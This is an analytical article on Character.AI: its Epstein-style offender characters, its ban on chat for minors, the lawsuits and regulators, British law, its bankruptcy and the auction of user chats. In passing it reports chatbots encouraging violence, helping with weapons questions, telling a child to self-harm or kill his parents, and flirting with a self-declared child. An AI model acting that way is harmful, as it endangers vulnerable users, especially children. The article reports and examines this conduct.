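There is little evidence that such characters cause crimes. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, warned against overstating their role as a catalyst for violence, since many users may just be morbidly curious. Peter Langman, a psychologist who studies school shootings, told Futurism that the characters would not cause an attack by themselves. He was more worried about someone already heading towards violence, who might take even a chatbot's indifference as permission. When Futurism's testers typed that they wanted to kill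 their classmates, the service didn't intervene.

In the CCDH tests, Character.AI's chatbots helped with questions about targets and weapons 83.3 percent of the time. Perplexity and Meta AI helped more often, but ASIS International reported that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged violence in seven cases. Those replies did not necessarily come from characters modelled on killers.

Gabrielle Shaw, who runs the National Association for People Abused in Childhood, a British charity for survivors, told *Metro* that offender characters risk normalising abuse and glamorising the people who commit it, and that they "make a joke of serious sexual crimes". She also fears that they retraumatise survivors and silence people who already find it hard to speak. These objections don't depend on users copying the characters, and they apply even if every user is an adult, so keeping children out would not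 address them.

These characters were public, so anyone searching for Epstein's name could come across one presented as a friend, though a survivor need never see a stranger's private chat. Adults do read novels and watch dramas about abusers, but there is some testimony that such characters hurt people who never use them. Garcia told Harrison Dupré that seeing chatbots mock her son traumatised her "all over again". It is harder to establish whether the characters make survivors of abuse less willing to speak, and Shaw described this only as a risk. Letting only the creator see such a character would meet part of her objection by keeping it out of search results. That user could still treat Epstein as a "bestie".

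## The ban on under-18 chat and the pressure from courts and regulators

On 29 October 2025, about a week after the Bureau's story came out, Character.AI announced that it would close open-ended chat (free conversation with a character) to everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit minors to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit over the following weeks. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported that the company would also fund a new non-profit, the AI Safety Lab, to work on the safety of AI entertainment.

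Until then, the company had relied on the age that users declared at sign-up, which was not enough to enforce a ban. It now promised to estimate ages with its own model and outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service (Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*). The estimates would be based partly on the type of character a person chose to chat with (EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*). If these methods left doubt, the company could ask for a face scan or government ID (TechBriefly's *Character AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025)).

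The ban ended minors' conversations with characters but left other parts of the site open to them. eSafety, the Australian regulator, lists videos, stories and streams among the features they could still use after November. According to EMARKETER, they could also generate images and reread their old chats. Because characters still appeared in what minors made and watched, the company still had to decide which ones teenagers could see, a job it had done badly in early 2025.

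### How far the Bureau's story contributed

Lucy Nash, the impact producer at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, presented the ban as a success for the Bureau. In its newsletter, she called the ban "a remarkable result" and wrote that such a quick response was almost unheard of in the technology industry. Her role gave her a professional interest in what the Bureau's stories achieved. She also reported the company's explanation that it had acted because of recent reports and growing concern among regulators.

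The Bureau's story was very probably one of those reports, but there were others. ParentsTogether Action had published its test the month before, and that test was more directly relevant to a ban on minors because the testers used children's accounts.

Regulators had been asking questions for longer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was examining how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, affected children. Australia's regulator sent Character.AI its legal notice that same October. Earlier in 2025, a group of state attorneys general had called on AI companies to stop chatbots from having sexually inappropriate conversations with children, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

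The company also faced lawsuits. Megan Garcia's was already a year old. In another, two families in Texas accused the company of psychologically abusing children aged 11 and 17. According to Nolan's summary of their suit, a chatbot told one child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

The announcement also suggests that the company had started work before the Bureau published. It already had an age model, outside suppliers, a schedule for reducing chat time and plans for a non-profit, and it could hardly have arranged all that in a week.

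The ban was also not an obvious response to the Bureau's findings, since an adult could still have talked to an Epstein character after 25 November. A company reacting mainly to the Bureau's story would have searched for more offender characters, but *Metro* found about 20 based on Epstein the following February. The new age checks did, however, address the service's failure to react when the Bureau's reporter gave her age.

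Character.AI also had a financial reason to ban minors from chat. Fewer than 10 percent of users declared an age under 18, but the families' lawsuits were about children. In 2026 the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, swore in court that potential investors had worried about the litigation, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). The ban would have limited the number of future cases, and the company would have lost fairly few users.

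The Bureau's story may still have affected the timing, perhaps leading the company to announce the ban in October rather than in November or December. A chatbot of Epstein that flirted with a user who said they were a child was easy to explain to the public, and defending it would have been embarrassing. Nolan cited it in her article on the ban. But the lawsuits and official inquiries would probably have led to a similar ban without the story.

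### Objections to the ban

Child safety advocates mostly welcomed the decision, though Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the age checks. Meetali Jain, whose organisation represented several of the families, called it a "good first step". She told Nolan that the company hadn't explained how it would verify ages or protect users' privacy while doing so.

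The plan to combine an age model with ID checks addresses part of this, but such a model mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. Suppose 2 million of the site's 20 million users were minors, and the model missed 10 percent of them and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the adults. Then 200,000 minors would keep chatting, and 360,000 adults would have to prove their age or lose access. A stricter model would catch more minors but also send more adults to the face scan.

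Jain also worried about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent on characters. Webb shared this concern. She called the ban "great" for preventing future harm but said it abruptly removed something vulnerable users relied on, and she began investigating chatbot addiction and withdrawal.

The company reduced chat time gradually, but the whole process took less than four weeks. A teenager who chatted for twelve hours a day, as the former user Webb interviewed sometimes had, would have dropped to two hours immediately. Being able to reread old conversations might have softened the loss for some, or made it harder to move on.

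On the other hand, a slower withdrawal would have left children talking to characters the company had just judged unsuitable for them. The company could have offered the heaviest users more help without extending their access. The ban also affected fewer people than Nash implied in her newsletter, which described about 20 million users and a sudden loss of access. Adults kept their chats, and at most 2 million minors, by declared age, lost theirs.

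In June 2026 the Bureau reported that some users had moved to less restricted services. This is a serious problem for a ban at a single company, because Character.AI had more safeguards than most of its smaller rivals. The ban would have helped teenagers who stopped using companion chatbots, but left those who switched to a service with fewer safeguards less protected than before. Judging its overall effect would require knowing how many teenagers did each.

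Character.AI's monthly users fell from about 20 million in 2025 to roughly 12 million by October 2026, according to KQED. The ban can explain only part of that drop, unless many more minors were using the site than had declared their age. The company had also introduced advertising and switched to cheaper models, either of which could have driven adults away.

Nearly a year after the ban, KQED also reported that the 12 million included at least 2 million children. That figure probably counts all accounts registered to minors, including any no longer in use, because the attorneys general gave almost the same number for registered accounts. It could also mean that very few children had left.

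Jain's last objection was that the ban left the design of the service unchanged. She argued that the features that made children dependent on characters did the same to adults. The announcement did not address this. A user who turned 18 the day after the ban could return to the same characters for as many hours as before.

### Whether British law covered "Bestie Epstein"

The Bureau's story also raised the question of whether the company had broken British law, since British children used the site. The main statute is the Online Safety Act 2023. Much of it concerns services where people encounter content posted by other users, so it does not easily apply to a chatbot's replies, which have no human author.

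Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, said in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that users make and share with others. "Bestie Epstein" was such a chatbot, so on Ofcom's reading the Act already covered it when Webb came across it a year later.

Other chatbots are harder to classify. A private character is not shared with anyone, and a chatbot supplied by the company may not have been created by a user. In 2025 an Ofcom director told MPs that parts of the law were unclear. A company could also challenge Ofcom's interpretation in court.

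Hosting an unpleasant chatbot does not necessarily breach the Act, even where it applies. The Act requires services to deal with illegal content and to protect children from certain legal content, such as pornography and material that encourages suicide. The published reply to Webb was not pornographic. The sender's intent can determine whether flirtatious messages to a child are criminal, but software has no intent.

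Webb told Nash that the Act was already out of date and had loopholes that companies could easily exploit. This may be one of those loopholes, although she didn't list them.

In February 2026 the British government promised to bring all AI chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. That promise mattered most for chatbots that users don't share with each other. It made less difference to a public character like "Bestie Epstein", which Ofcom already considered covered and whose quoted reply to Webb was not clearly illegal. The stronger argument against Character.AI in Britain would rest on the Act's duties to protect children and on how little the company did in 2025 to find out which users were children.

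### The settlements and the bankruptcy

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled several of the families' lawsuits, including Garcia's, so no jury decided whether Character.AI was liable for its chatbots' words. According to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the suits accused the platform of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. A trial would not have tested whether a company may host an imitation of Epstein, because the suits were about what chatbots had written to particular children.

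The settlements did not end the company's legal troubles. Adams told the court that autumn that 46 states and territories were investigating it.

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It said it would close the platform if nobody made a suitable offer to keep it running.

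Legal costs contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, but they weren't the main problem. Koebler reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) that by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without those costs. Running the chatbots cost more than users and advertisers paid. The figures below come from Adams's declaration, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The two 2026 averages are calculated from eight-month totals.

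| Item | Million dollars per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Revenue from all sources, best month on record | 5.3 |

The company halved its computing bill by renting cheaper hardware and adapting openly available models instead of developing its own, but it still lost money. Even if every month of 2026 had matched its best month for revenue, computing and salaries alone would have exceeded revenue by more than $4 million a month. In August, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

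Character.AI was already losing money heavily while minors could still chat, so the Bureau's story did not bankrupt it. At most, the story contributed to a ban that drove away some users. Larger AI companies have similar costs, but Koebler pointed out that they have been able to raise more money or, like Google and Meta, fund AI from their advertising income.

### The sale of the chats

Three days after the filing, the Minnesota Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) that 40 attorneys general wanted protections for children and consumers in any sale. The court approved rules for the bidding on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

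Ten days later, Character.AI chose an opening bidder called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of the company's liabilities. The assets for sale included the platform and the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure would reveal the backer's investment strategy (Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge allowed the bid to open the auction only if the company named the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

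On 23 November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia filed an objection. The records included conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, some with characters posing as therapists or physicians. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if Character.AI had flagged that user. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could ignore the company's privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data and resell the records.

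The attorneys general argued that bankruptcy did not release the company from privacy law or from its own promises. In its privacy policy, the company had told users "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The attorneys general also cited the federal rule requiring companies to get a parent's permission before sharing personal information about a child under 13. They wanted the court to reject the terms, or at least to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

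The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale involving user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Such an expert advises the judge but doesn't decide whether the sale goes ahead.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December after raising its offer to $24.7 million in cash, as The News International (2026) reported in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*. The company valued the bid, including its other terms, at over $32 million. A second bidder, Immersive Holdings, will get the platform if the deal falls through. Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of the company's technology, which covers training and safety code but no user data (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

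The company made one large concession in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), which said that no accounts of under-18 users, or data associated with them, would go to the buyer. The company also denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running and needed the records so that users could continue their chats.

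This meets only part of the states' objection. The states wanted to protect everything users had written as minors, but the company's promise refers to "under-18 users". The sale could therefore include the chats of people who have since grown up, such as someone who confided in a "therapist" character at 16, in 2024, and is now 18. The buyer will also get the chats of children who signed up with an adult's birthday, unless the newer age checks caught them.

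The sale still includes adults' sensitive chats. The company's explanation is reasonable as far as it goes, since a chat service is of little use to people without their past conversations. But the business was losing millions of dollars a month, so the buyer will be under pressure to find new income, and the chat records are one possible source. Smirks and Pangs has said it is committed to the platform's safety and privacy standards. That commitment would protect users much better if it were a condition of the sale, which the states could ask a court to enforce.

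The new owner will also take over the characters and the job of finding any more like "Bestie Epstein". It is unclear who will do that work. Disney has said it will hire most of Character.AI's workforce, Harrison Dupré reported. The original agreement with Smirks and Pangs required it to hire only one employee, the company's top lawyer, according to the Illinois Attorney General. The judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company hopes to complete them by the end of the month.
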